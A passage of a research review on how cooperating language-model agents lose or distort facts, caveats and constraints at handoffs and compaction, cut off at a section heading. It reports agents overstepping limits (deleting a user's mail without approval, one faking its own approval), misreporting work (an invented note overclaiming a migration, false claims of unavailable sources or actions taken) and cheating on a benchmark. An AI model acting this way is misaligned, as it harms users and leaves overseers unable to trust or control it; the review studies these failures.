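# Information loss and distortion at handoffs between cooperating language-model agents

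## What a handoff between agents is, and how it can lose or change information

A handoff between language-model agents is the transfer of work, results or responsibility from one agent (the sender) to another (the receiver). The sender usually writes a short account of what it did, and the receiver works from that account without seeing most of the history behind it. If the account omits or changes something, the receiver starts with incomplete or wrong information, and so may every agent after it. This happens even when there is no attacker and all the agents are trying to do the task.

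### Agents, orchestrators and pipelines

A language model turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The program sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies, often with a request to run a tool such as a file read or a shell command. The program runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model replies without requesting a tool. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to fix a type error, and the agent reads the file, patches it and runs the tests. An agent's record is the full log of the instructions it received, what it saw and what it did.

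In larger systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents, which each do one part and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system, built on the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own history. They send back condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether it needs more.

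Every subagent involves two handoffs, the lead agent's assignment to it and its report back. Assignments can fail as badly as reports. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

In a pipeline, the agents work in a fixed order. For example, a reviewer records a finding, a planner works it into a plan, and an executor acts on the plan. Each transfer between agents is called a hop, and the system's final action or output is called the endpoint.

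A handoff sometimes transfers responsibility along with the work. *Handoff Tool*, a page in Docker's documentation for its agent software, describes two ways to involve another agent. The first agent can delegate a sub-task and collect the result, or it can hand over the live conversation, after which the new agent deals with the user directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends delegation when one main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. A handoff can also occur when a job is interrupted. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task and had a second agent take over the half-edited code.

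### Why the receiver seldom gets the whole record

Every model has a context window, a hard limit on how much text it can take in during one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, but a long job can still exceed it. Well before the limit, models reason less well as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. Tirmazi and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues showing that accuracy also drops when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long input.

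Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost of summarizing a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. Having Fable 5 reduce it to 100,000 tokens costs $8 for reading the history and $5 for writing the summary, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Most deployed agents carry an existing summary forward to avoid repeating this expense and delay for each new request, even though the full history is still stored.

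Anthropic advises developers to use a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that they won't need again. The subagent does the task separately and returns a summary. Leaving out detail is therefore a large part of the reason for using subagents, and a fix that sent everything back would remove that benefit.

Developers decide how much information one agent passes to another. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, describes a default in which the subagent does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. The parent passes on only the prompt it writes for the subagent, so that prompt must include any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions the subagent needs. The parent gets back only the subagent's final message, which it may summarise before the user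 sees it. Developers can instead choose a "fork", which copies the whole conversation into the subagent. In OpenAI's kit, the agent receiving a handoff sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter.

### The four usual forms

Leaving aside mixtures and variants, work passes from one agent to another in four forms:

- The full record. The receiver gets the sender's whole log, dead ends included.
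- A free-text summary. A model writes a prose account of the work so far. Usually the sender writes it, though Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, also had the incoming model write the summary from the sender's log.
- A structured form. The note has fixed fields that follow a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and data types a message must have. In KC and Budathoki's version, software fills in some fields from the logs, such as the changed source files and the latest test command, and the sending agent completes the rest.
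- The shared files alone. The receiver gets the original task and the files as the sender left them, and has to work out the history from those.

A handoff note here means the text or structured data that the receiver gets in place of the record. It can be much shorter than the record. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the median starting prompt was 87,000 characters long with the full log, 9,800 with a summary, 10,000 with the structured form and 7,200 with the files alone. Every receiver needs roughly those 7,200 characters anyway, so a note of about 3,000 characters replaced about 80,000 characters of log. The best form for the receiver depends on the models and the direction of the handoff.

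### Compaction, a handoff to oneself

An agent that works long enough has to hand its work off to itself. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes compaction as summarising a conversation that is nearing the context limit and restarting from the summary. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this automatically when token use crosses a threshold. Later compactions summarise a history that already contains the earlier summary. *Context engineering* calls the method "lossy by design" and warns that an aggressive summary can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

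Tirmazi and colleagues formalize that last difficulty by modeling compaction by generation as a game. A condenser turns the history $X$ into a message $m = \mathrm{Cond}(X)$ of at most $B$ bits. A question $q$ arrives afterward, and the answer $\mathrm{Int}(m, q)$ has to come from the message and the question alone. They prove that the smallest budget $B$ that keeps the expected error at or below a chosen level equals the one-way communication complexity of a matching two-party problem. In that problem, one party holds the data and sends a single message, and the other must use it to answer a question the first party never saw.

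This is also a fair description of a sender writing a handoff note. The theorem concerns how much information must be passed on, regardless of who reads it, so it applies to a handoff note just as it does to a compaction summary, provided the receiver can consult nothing else. Experiments on what is lost in compaction summaries are therefore also evidence about handoffs.

Unlike a handoff, compaction involves no second agent with its own role or instructions. The program gives the model the same system prompt at every call, before and after compaction, so a rule written there survives, whereas a fresh subagent doesn't get its parent's system prompt. The model that writes the compaction summary also doesn't have to predict what an agent with a different job will need. Ganz and colleagues come closer to a handoff by using compaction between two different models, but both models have the same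 task, tools and prompts.

### Omission, distortion and the sender's own mistakes

Omission means that something the receiver needs is in the record but not in the note. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one agent handled a phone application and another supervised. The phone agent did not pass on the required username format, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The logins failed repeatedly, and so did the task. The two agents were exchanging ordinary language within a single framework. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats would prevent failures like this one, because the underlying problem is that agents misjudge what other agents need to know.

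Distortion is harder to spot than loss because the handoff note still includes the information, but its content or force differs from the record. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that nobody may share outside the company before a security review. The reviewing agent flags that the approval is missing. The handoff note calls the approval a formality for afterwards, and the next agent tries to send the document. Searching the note for the word "approval" would not reveal the distortion, because the word is there.

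Both differ from an error the sender made before writing the handoff. If the reviewer had overlooked the missing approval, a note that omitted it would have accurately reported mistaken work. Sun and colleagues separate the two cases by fixing the true permissions in advance and keeping only runs in which the reviewer correctly identified the problem, so any information missing afterwards was lost in the handoff. Passing on the full record loses nothing, but as Ganz and colleagues point out, the receiver may then inherit mistakes it would not have made itself.

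These failures look alike from the outside. Cemri and colleagues note that information can be missing because an agent withheld it, because an agent ignored what another had sent, or because the history was poorly managed. Telling these causes apart requires comparing the record with the handoff note and checking what the receiver did next.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A company has an agent move its billing data, 15 tables in all, to a new database. The instructions contain one firm condition: write nothing to production, the live system that bills customers, before the finance department approves. The agent migrates 14 of the 15 tables. It checks refunds on a 2% sample and finds no mismatch. Finance has not yet approved. The agent then hands the job on with this note:

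```json
{
  "status": "complete",
  "tables_migrated": 15,
  "validation": "passed",
  "next_step": "switch production"
}
```

Suppose the schema requires exactly these four fields: a status of "in progress", "complete" or "failed"; a table count that is a whole number from 0 to 15; a validation result of "passed" or "failed"; and a next step written as text. The handoff passes the type check because 15 is a whole number and the other values are text, the range check because 15 is within the limits, and the schema check because every required field is present with a permitted value. A table count of 14 would also have passed, so these checks cannot show which count is correct.

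| In the record | In the note | What went wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 14 of 15 tables migrated | 15 tables, status complete | A fact changed (distortion) |
| Refunds checked on a 2% sample | Validation passed | A caveat disappeared (omission) |
| No writes to production before finance approves | Next step: switch production | A constraint disappeared (omission) |

A caveat is a qualification that limits how far anyone can rely on a finding. It matters here because 49 of every 50 refunds remain unchecked, and a receiver who reads only "passed" may treat all of them as sound. Overclaiming is reporting more work or more success than the record supports, and this note contains two examples, the table count and the validation. A constraint is a condition on what an agent may do. The schema has no field for constraints, so when one is left out, a checker finds no empty field. Worse, the next step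 in the note is the action that the missing constraint forbids for now.

Nothing crashes, because the note contains no malformed values or impossible operations that would make the software stop. The receiver reads four valid fields and issues a valid command to switch production. If it has the necessary access, the command runs, and nobody may notice the problem until a customer is billed.

Even a more capable receiver could not have caught the problem from the note alone. If the agent in another migration really did move all 15 tables, check every refund and obtain finance's approval, its note could be identical. A receiver that has only the note cannot tell the two migrations apart, so if it goes ahead with the safe one, it will also go ahead with the dangerous one. It could distrust all such notes, but that would hold up the safe migration too.

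To tell them apart, the receiver has to look at something else, and some of the three losses are easier to recover than others. Counting the tables in the new database would reveal the missing one in seconds. Checking the remaining refunds takes more work, and the receiver would need some reason to think the job was unfinished. KC and Budathoki told their receiving agents to treat notes as historical evidence and to inspect the repository before relying on them. Doing this would probably reveal the missing table, but it might well not reveal the approval rule, which was in the sender's instructions and left no trace in the database. The receiver can't learn that the rule exists unless it is in the note or the receiver gets it from finance or from whoever set the task.

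## How often failure studies find handoff problems

Most estimates of how often handoffs go wrong come from a single dataset. Cemri and colleagues collected runs of multi-agent systems, listed the ways those runs failed in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and counted how often each failure appeared. There is little other data to compare it with. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brought together 27 papers on agent failures, only two of which dealt mainly with coordination between agents.

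### What MAST counted

The final version appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company in which agents play different roles. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The models were mostly from the GPT-4 series and Claude 3.7, which newer models have replaced. An earlier version reported failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for six of the frameworks. Only ChatDev and MetaGPT were tested on the same benchmark, so those rates can't be used to rank all six.

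MAST sorts failures into 14 modes under three headings:

- Specification issues: disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing conversation history, and not recognising when the task is finished.
- Inter-agent misalignment: resetting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own stated reasoning.
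- Task verification: stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly.

People built this list by reading about 150 logs, called traces. They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Three annotators scored 0.24 on the first five traces. After they revised the definitions, they scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on five more. The published figure of 0.88 equals the average of those last two scores.

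OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the remaining traces. With worked examples in its prompt, it reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels from the last round and found 77% of the failures that people had marked.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair one of the systems, ChatDev running on GPT-4o, which originally solved 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. It solved 34.4% with clearer descriptions of each agent's role, and 40.6% with an added step that checked the program against the high-level aims of the task. These gains work out to three and five more tasks solved. Neither change was aimed at what the agents put in their messages, so the experiment is evidence for clearer roles and better checking but provides little evidence about repairing handoffs.

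### Whether withholding is a major category

Articles about MAST often present poor communication as one of its main findings. Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing*, for example, lists withholding information and ignoring input among the key failure modes and calls them "crucial communication breakdowns".

Withholding is the MAST mode closest to an omission in a handoff note, and the paper illustrates it with the phone case. In the log, the phone agent opened the app's documentation, which described the username as the account's phone number. It still tried the email address the supervisor had given it, then reported that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning that the username should be a phone number.

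In the final counts, the six inter-agent modes make up about 32% of all failure labels, but withholding information accounts for only 0.85%. Another of the six, acting against one's own stated reasoning, accounts for 13.2%, and an agent can do that without ever receiving a message. The "inter-agent misalignment" category therefore includes many failures that have nothing to do with passing information.

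A fairer estimate counts only the failure modes in which information plausibly fails to pass from one agent or stage to the next. The table does this for all three versions of the study. The rows marked "sum" are totals calculated from the published shares. They include lost history, which Cemri and colleagues list under specification issues.

| Share of failure labels | March 2025 | April 2025 | Final version |
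| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Withholding information | 6.02% | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 4.71% | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| Losing conversation history | 2.36% | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| Resetting the conversation | 5.50% | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| Narrow handoff share (sum) | 18.6% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 2.09% | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| Wider handoff share (sum) | 20.7% | 19.1% | 14.6% |
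| Acting against stated reasoning | 7.59% | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| All six inter-agent modes | 31.4% | 36.9% | about 32% |

In the final figures, handoff problems make up just under 8% of labels, or about 15% if failing to ask for clarification counts as one. Whether it should count is debatable, because a receiving agent that guesses instead of asking has often been given an incomplete assignment, but may also have misread a complete one. These percentages are shares of labels, not runs, since one run can have several labels.

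The common claim had more support when it started. In the March version of the paper by Cemri and colleagues, withheld information and ignored input together made up 10.7% of labels (the sum of their separate shares). In the final version, they make up 2.75%. Gradient Flow uses the March version's category shares of 37%, 31% and 31%.

The category shares also changed. In April they were roughly 42% for specification, 37% for inter-agent misalignment and 21% for verification. Secondary accounts sometimes combine figures from different versions. For example, *Why Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail (and How to Build Ones That Don't)* (Pan, 2025) cites the final dataset's 1,642 traces but attributes about 79% of failures to specification and coordination, which is the sum of the first two April shares. Those shares came from a little over 200 traces.

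Part of the change between versions comes from the mix of systems, because each framework fails in its own way. AppWorld runs tend to stop too early, while OpenManus runs repeat steps. Adding a framework or changing the number of runs from each one therefore changes the overall shares of failure types, even if no system's behavior changes.

The labelling probably changed as well. The published percentages fit totals of 382 labels in March and 601 in April. With those totals, labels for withholding would have fallen from 23 to 10, and labels for ignored input from 18 to 1. Adding data should not reduce a count, so if the April dataset kept the March traces, some of their labels must have changed.

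The agreement scores are weak evidence that annotators label withholding consistently. The April traces had about three labels each. At that rate, the ten traces behind the 0.88 score would have around 30 labels, and from April's share for withholding we would expect only about half a label of that type. The annotators may agree very well on repeated steps and still have had almost no chance to disagree about a withheld fact. The broad result that labelled withholding is uncommon doesn't depend on such fine distinctions. Withholding also appeared in only two of a separate set of 400 runs with open models.

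### What annotators cannot see

Agents may lose information more often than the low counts of withholding suggest, because omissions are hard to spot. To label one, an annotator has to compare what the sender saw with what it sent, in traces that average more than 15,000 lines. In the phone case, repeated login errors pointed to the missing fact. The billing migration described earlier would give an annotator no such sign, because its note is well formed, the receiver's command succeeds, and no agent reports a problem.

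How often a study finds handoff problems also depends on how it defines failure. Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed when it does not achieve the task's aims. Many of their tasks involve writing programs or solving problems with checkable answers, and these tasks contain few approvals or caveats that an agent could lose and still get the answer right. An agent that drops the warning "I tested this on a small sample" may still deliver a program that passes.

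Annotators applied the labels for withholding information almost entirely to failed runs. This may be because withholding information usually makes a run fail. It may equally be because annotators look for an explanation when a run fails and overlook the same omission when one succeeds. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a visible symptom can have several causes. MAST has separate labels for the different reasons a receiver may lack a fact, but some failure modes with similar symptoms tend to occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automated annotator might confuse these modes. At least two of their worked examples involve information lost between agents but carry a different label.

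A study that starts from ordinary logs has no answer key like the permissions that Sun and colleagues fixed in advance.

### Agents that hold different files

Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover what passes between agents in more detail. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran teams in which each agent worked in a separate container with its own documents, tools and credentials. An agent could look up the others in a directory, but it could learn what they knew only by sending them a message.

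The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios and uses much newer models than MAST did, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In 374 of the scenarios (a calculated figure), the agents shared a goal, such as preparing a legal memo from documents divided among several specialists. In the others, such as price negotiations, the agents' interests differed at least partly, and an agent might have good reason to withhold information.

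Shekkizhar and colleagues describe 20 failure modes in four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping facts and records consistent, verifying claims, and staying faithful to the person or organisation the agent works for. One mode, scope distortion, is very close to losing a constraint at a handoff. An agent passes on a task but drops, narrows or broadens one of its conditions, such as a price ceiling or a required approval.

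In another of the paper's cases, a constraint was lost after it reached the coordinating agent, which was handling a customer's request for a special discount. The coordinator asked a legal specialist for any official decision and received a record approving the discount on conditions, including price protection for at most 12 months and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never forwarded the record to the agent that managed the customer database, and its only message to that agent was a lookup request. The final database entry failed the checks for linked evidence, for the limits on the terms, and for the decision itself. The paper classifies the case as delegation without integration, so a count of scope distortion alone would miss it.

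An agent that lacks information may also falsely report that nobody supplied it. In one run, the lead agent had to report on whether a property complied with zoning law. The only other agent on the team, a records reviewer, had the text of the law, but the lead never contacted the reviewer. It wrote that the excerpts "were not furnished" and took every legal standard from the zoning report's own account of the law. A model grading the result against a rubric gave it 0.91 out of 1. The lead had disclosed a real gap, but anyone reading the memo would conclude that the text was unavailable, when the lead could have obtained it with a single message.

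False reports of this kind spread easily because the receivers do not test them. In another scenario, one analyst was the only agent with access to the web. The sandbox blocked its two calls to the built-in page-fetching tool, and the analyst told its colleague that it could not look anything up. It never tried the command line, which another analyst in the same position used successfully to reach the web. The team failed the task. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes redid arithmetic. Agents also sometimes claimed to have taken actions they had not.

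The study reports some frequencies. For example, among runs in which agents exchanged messages, the lead more often filed its work before a contacted colleague had replied when the team was larger. The researchers used automated agents to tag the logs and checked the consequential tags by hand. But they say that their claims concern which failures occur, not how often, and that the tagging may have missed some. The results therefore can't replace the 8% or 15% from MAST with a better number. They do show that newer models still lose constraints and misreport what is available, and that a respectable final score can hide these failures.

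### Information that arrives and goes unused

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models on subjects that included medicine, finance, coding and ethics, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers based the taxonomy on the 3,211 wrong-answer debates that lasted more than one round.

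Its six broad categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Language models did most of the sorting. As a check, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates without first seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed labels.

Failures of recovery, where the group does not correct a mistake, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. These are shares of debates, and one debate can have several errors, so they are not comparable with MAST's shares of labels. A debate also differs from a handoff because every agent has the question, so no agent depends on another agent's summary to learn the task.

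The study does bear on what happens after a message is delivered. Groups that had agreed too early later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times the rate in comparable debates, and ignored a tool's result in 11.6%, 2.79 times the comparable rate. In those cases an agent had supplied the information but the group did not use it, and a complete handoff note can fail in the same way.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, with the outcome hidden during annotation. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps misreading the question, appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. A study of failed runs alone cannot show which faults are linked to failure, because a fault that appears in most failures may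 be just as common in successes.

Of the design changes compared, giving the agents retrieval had the largest effect. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. An agent that can consult the original sources depends less on what the other agents pass on, which probably matters as much in handoffs as in debates.

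Pitre and colleagues then built an early-warning system. They trained a model on 304 debates to predict whether certain errors, including premature consensus, would appear in the next round. The model used patterns in the answers, such as disagreement, switching and stated confidence, and did not read the messages. They report very high recall, meaning that their monitors caught nearly all the errors they were meant to catch. A monitor that raised an alarm in every round would also have perfect recall, so its usefulness depends on the number of false alarms. The method would be hard to apply to a caveat dropped at a handoff, because a single handoff note has no sequence of changing answers to monitor, and a receiver misled by the note may be perfectly confident.

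### Whether better protocols would help

Developers can respond to these failures by standardising how agents talk to each other, but Cemri and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They say the agents lack theory of mind, meaning a grasp of what someone else knows and needs. Separate benchmarks test this ability directly.

The newer study partly supports them. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the agent-to-agent protocol with a direct relay and found no systematic effect on outcomes, so the way a message is sent seems to matter much less than its content.

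A protocol can also govern what a message must contain. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend required fields for an agent's capabilities, the origin of its information and what it may disclose, and prefer these over further instructions in the prompt. They also observed that agents' factual claims were checked only where the surrounding system forced a check. For scope distortion, they propose changes to both the protocol and the model. However, they have not tested the new fields, and an agent can fill in a required field with false information.

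The phone case is limited evidence for the theory-of-mind explanation because the log fits another explanation equally well. The theory-of-mind explanation is that the agent understood the username rule but failed to see that its supervisor needed it. The agent may instead have read the documentation, never connected it with the rejected login, and sincerely believed the credentials were wrong. If so, better insight into the supervisor would not have helped. In either case, software that automatically attached the documentation for a rejected input to the error report would have supplied the missing fact.

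Cemri and colleagues list standardised communication protocols among possible remedies. They also argue that many failures come from system design rather than the limits of individual models, which is in tension with blaming a model's poor grasp of what others know. The wording of the task also matters. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, lead agents often did not contact the other agents when the assignment omitted who held the missing documents, but contacted them when it included this. An agent that asks the right colleague after one line is added to its instructions can evidently use the information once it knows where to look. A directory or a protocol could supply that line every time.

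## What summaries leave out: facts, caveats and limits

Researchers can count omissions more easily if they first list the facts and rules in the record, then look for each one in the summary. Three groups did this in 2026. A fourth removed rules from summaries to see how agents would behave without them. Their results suggest that summaries usually keep what the next step of the task needs, but are much less reliable at keeping rules about what an agent must not do. Summaries may be just as unreliable about how certain a finding is, though few experiments have measured this.

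### Facts and the rules attached to them

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 short conversations containing both facts that the next agent needs and rules about how it may use or share information. For example, a meeting coordinator needs to know that someone is unavailable, but must not learn that the reason is an appointment with an immigration lawyer. A language model turns the conversation into a handoff note. A second model then gives each rule a score $s_i$: 1 if the note preserves it, 0.75 if it paraphrases it, 0.35 if it weakens it and 0 if it leaves it out. For a note with $n$ rules, survival is the average score:

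$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Facts get a survival score in the same way. The judging model agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 100 items.

| Model | Rules, no hard limit | Rules, 40-word note | Rules, 25-word note | Facts, 25-word note |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

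In the 25-word notes, 25% to 39% of the rules were missing altogether, depending on the model, but none of the facts were. A larger flagship model did no better, scoring 0.53 for rules and 0.98 for facts.

The conversations average only 29 words, so summarizing them requires much less compression than a real handoff. Even GPT-5-mini's shortest notes were a little over half the length of the originals. Lack of space can't fully explain the omissions, because when DeepSeek wrote free prose with no length limit, its notes were about 63% longer than the conversations and still left out 11% of the rules.

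The comparison favours facts because the experiment scores only those that the next agent needs, which any competent note would include. It therefore doesn't show that facts in general survive this well. Wang, Goyal and colleagues also report almost no correlation between rule survival and fact survival across notes. This adds little, because nearly every note scored close to 1 on facts, leaving hardly any variation to correlate.

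They repeated the measurement on 493 agent logs from PrivacyLens, a dataset that other researchers built. Each log comes with one norm about who may receive a piece of information, which they used as the rule. Rules scored 0.47 in ordinary prose notes and 0.28 in brief ones, while facts stayed at 0.95 or above. If some logs never state their norm in words, a low score on those logs would mean that the model failed to infer the rule rather than dropped it.

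### An inbox before and after compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, posted that she had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her inbox. The deletions reportedly began after the inbox's size triggered compaction. One user's account of one session can't establish the cause, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the same situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

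The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and could list, read and delete mail. The inbox held 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to go through it all and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program replaced it with a summary. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

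The researchers continued each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, which gave 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted mail in 30 sessions afterwards. When the scripted user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

Five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, and these were used in 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted mail in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint. Losing the constraint therefore made deletion much more likely, but agents still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it.

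Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a session in which the summary dropped the constraint and also presented the task as deleting promotional and spam mail, although the user had asked only for suggestions. This distortion is worse than omission alone because the agent now reads an instruction to do what the user had ruled out.

Repeating the rule didn't always work. One agent wrote its own statement resembling approval, then deleted a message. Another asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight messages.

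The experiment used one model, and its 100 sessions shared only 20 histories. It also had no group that continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so some of the increase could come from agents being further into the job. The fall from 30 to 13 is better evidence that the missing rule mattered, because both groups started from the same summaries and the same mailbox.

### How often compaction drops a constraint

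The same researchers built a larger test, CONPACT, for what they call side constraints, which are user instructions that govern how an agent works and continue to apply as the session goes on. They wrote 15, such as drafting emails without sending them, keeping a phone number out of files, and using metric units. They placed each in the first message of a long history, had a model summarise the history, and checked whether the summary still contained the instruction.

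The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived. The general prompt is a compaction prompt that Anthropic publishes. OpenClaw uses the other prompt, which has a section reserved for constraints and preferences.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
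| gpt-oss-120b, constraints section | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, constraints section | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues give an overall average of 17%, but this doesn't describe any particular system. It includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both retained almost nothing. The rows above average about 9% for the open-weight models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, which had longer histories to summarise (220,000 tokens instead of 100,000).

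The chat results need some caution because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations, with the constraint at the start and a long series of other requests after it. The constraint begins "For the rest of this session", but a summariser could reasonably treat it as lapsed.

Retention depends heavily on the length of the history, and reached about 90% with tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. Summaries hardly grow as the history gets longer. Those from gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one, so the longer history has ten times as much material to fit into nearly the same space, which leaves less room for each instruction.

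Whether a summary keeps a constraint also depends on where the constraint appears in the history. In the longer tool-use histories, the same model and prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request to summarise, which comes straight after the history. This is a problem in practice because people tend to state their conditions when they first assign a job.

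Real coding sessions look considerably better. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 sessions between users and Anthropic's Claude Code and had a language model extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept about 81% of them, or 75.5% according to a second judging model. The losses were uneven:

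- Feature requirements, which describe what to build: 6.2% lost.
- Process instructions, which describe how to work: 35.9% lost.
- Scope exclusions, which say what not to do or touch: 36.8% lost.

Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from different definitions of a constraint. Salle and colleagues count feature requirements as constraints, while CONPACT excludes the main task. The coding summaries kept roughly 74% of the constraints that were not feature requirements (calculated from the published shares), which is still far above most of the CONPACT results. The rest of the gap probably reflects stronger models and constraints more closely related to the work. The 81% may also be somewhat too high, because a model extracted the constraints. If it overlooked an inconspicuous instruction, that instruction was not counted, and the summariser may well have missed it too.

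Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the histories of the coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

Salle and colleagues also examined ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. Agents must follow three rules: they must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, even though the summarisation prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Across all summaries in a run, including later ones that repeated gaps from earlier ones, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

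Agents cheated on this benchmark, but they started before the first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries can't explain why they started. The cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in its summary.

The loss would not have shown up in task scores. When the researchers forced compaction earlier and therefore more often, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Both models could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules were only in the conversation.

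### Why rules drop out

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without the rules, though it may do so incorrectly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation in *The Missing Boundary*, which is that people and models naturally describe progress in positive terms, such as what is finished and what comes next, and a summary can read well without saying what not to do.

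Neither group tested its explanation directly. The coding sessions fit it, but they also fit a simpler explanation based on repetition. A feature requirement comes up again in the plan, the code and the tests, whereas "don't touch that folder" may appear only once. CONPACT partly supports the repetition explanation. Repeating a constraint at up to ten places in the history raised retention quickly, and further repetition helped less. In the GitHub histories, where agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, even the method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5%.

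Repetition doesn't explain the losses in *Facts Without Rules*, however, because a 29-word conversation is too short for facts to be repeated. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether models treat rules as framing around the real content by changing each rule's label from "context" to "instructions" while keeping its wording. Rule survival changed by at most about 0.07 in either direction, which doesn't support the idea. But a label is a weak cue, and the experiment doesn't show whether models drop rules because the next step doesn't need them.

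In GPT-5-mini's 25-word notes, explicit bans on disclosure survived better than any other kind of rule, at 0.87, so negative wording alone doesn't seem to be why summaries drop rules.

### What agents do without the rule

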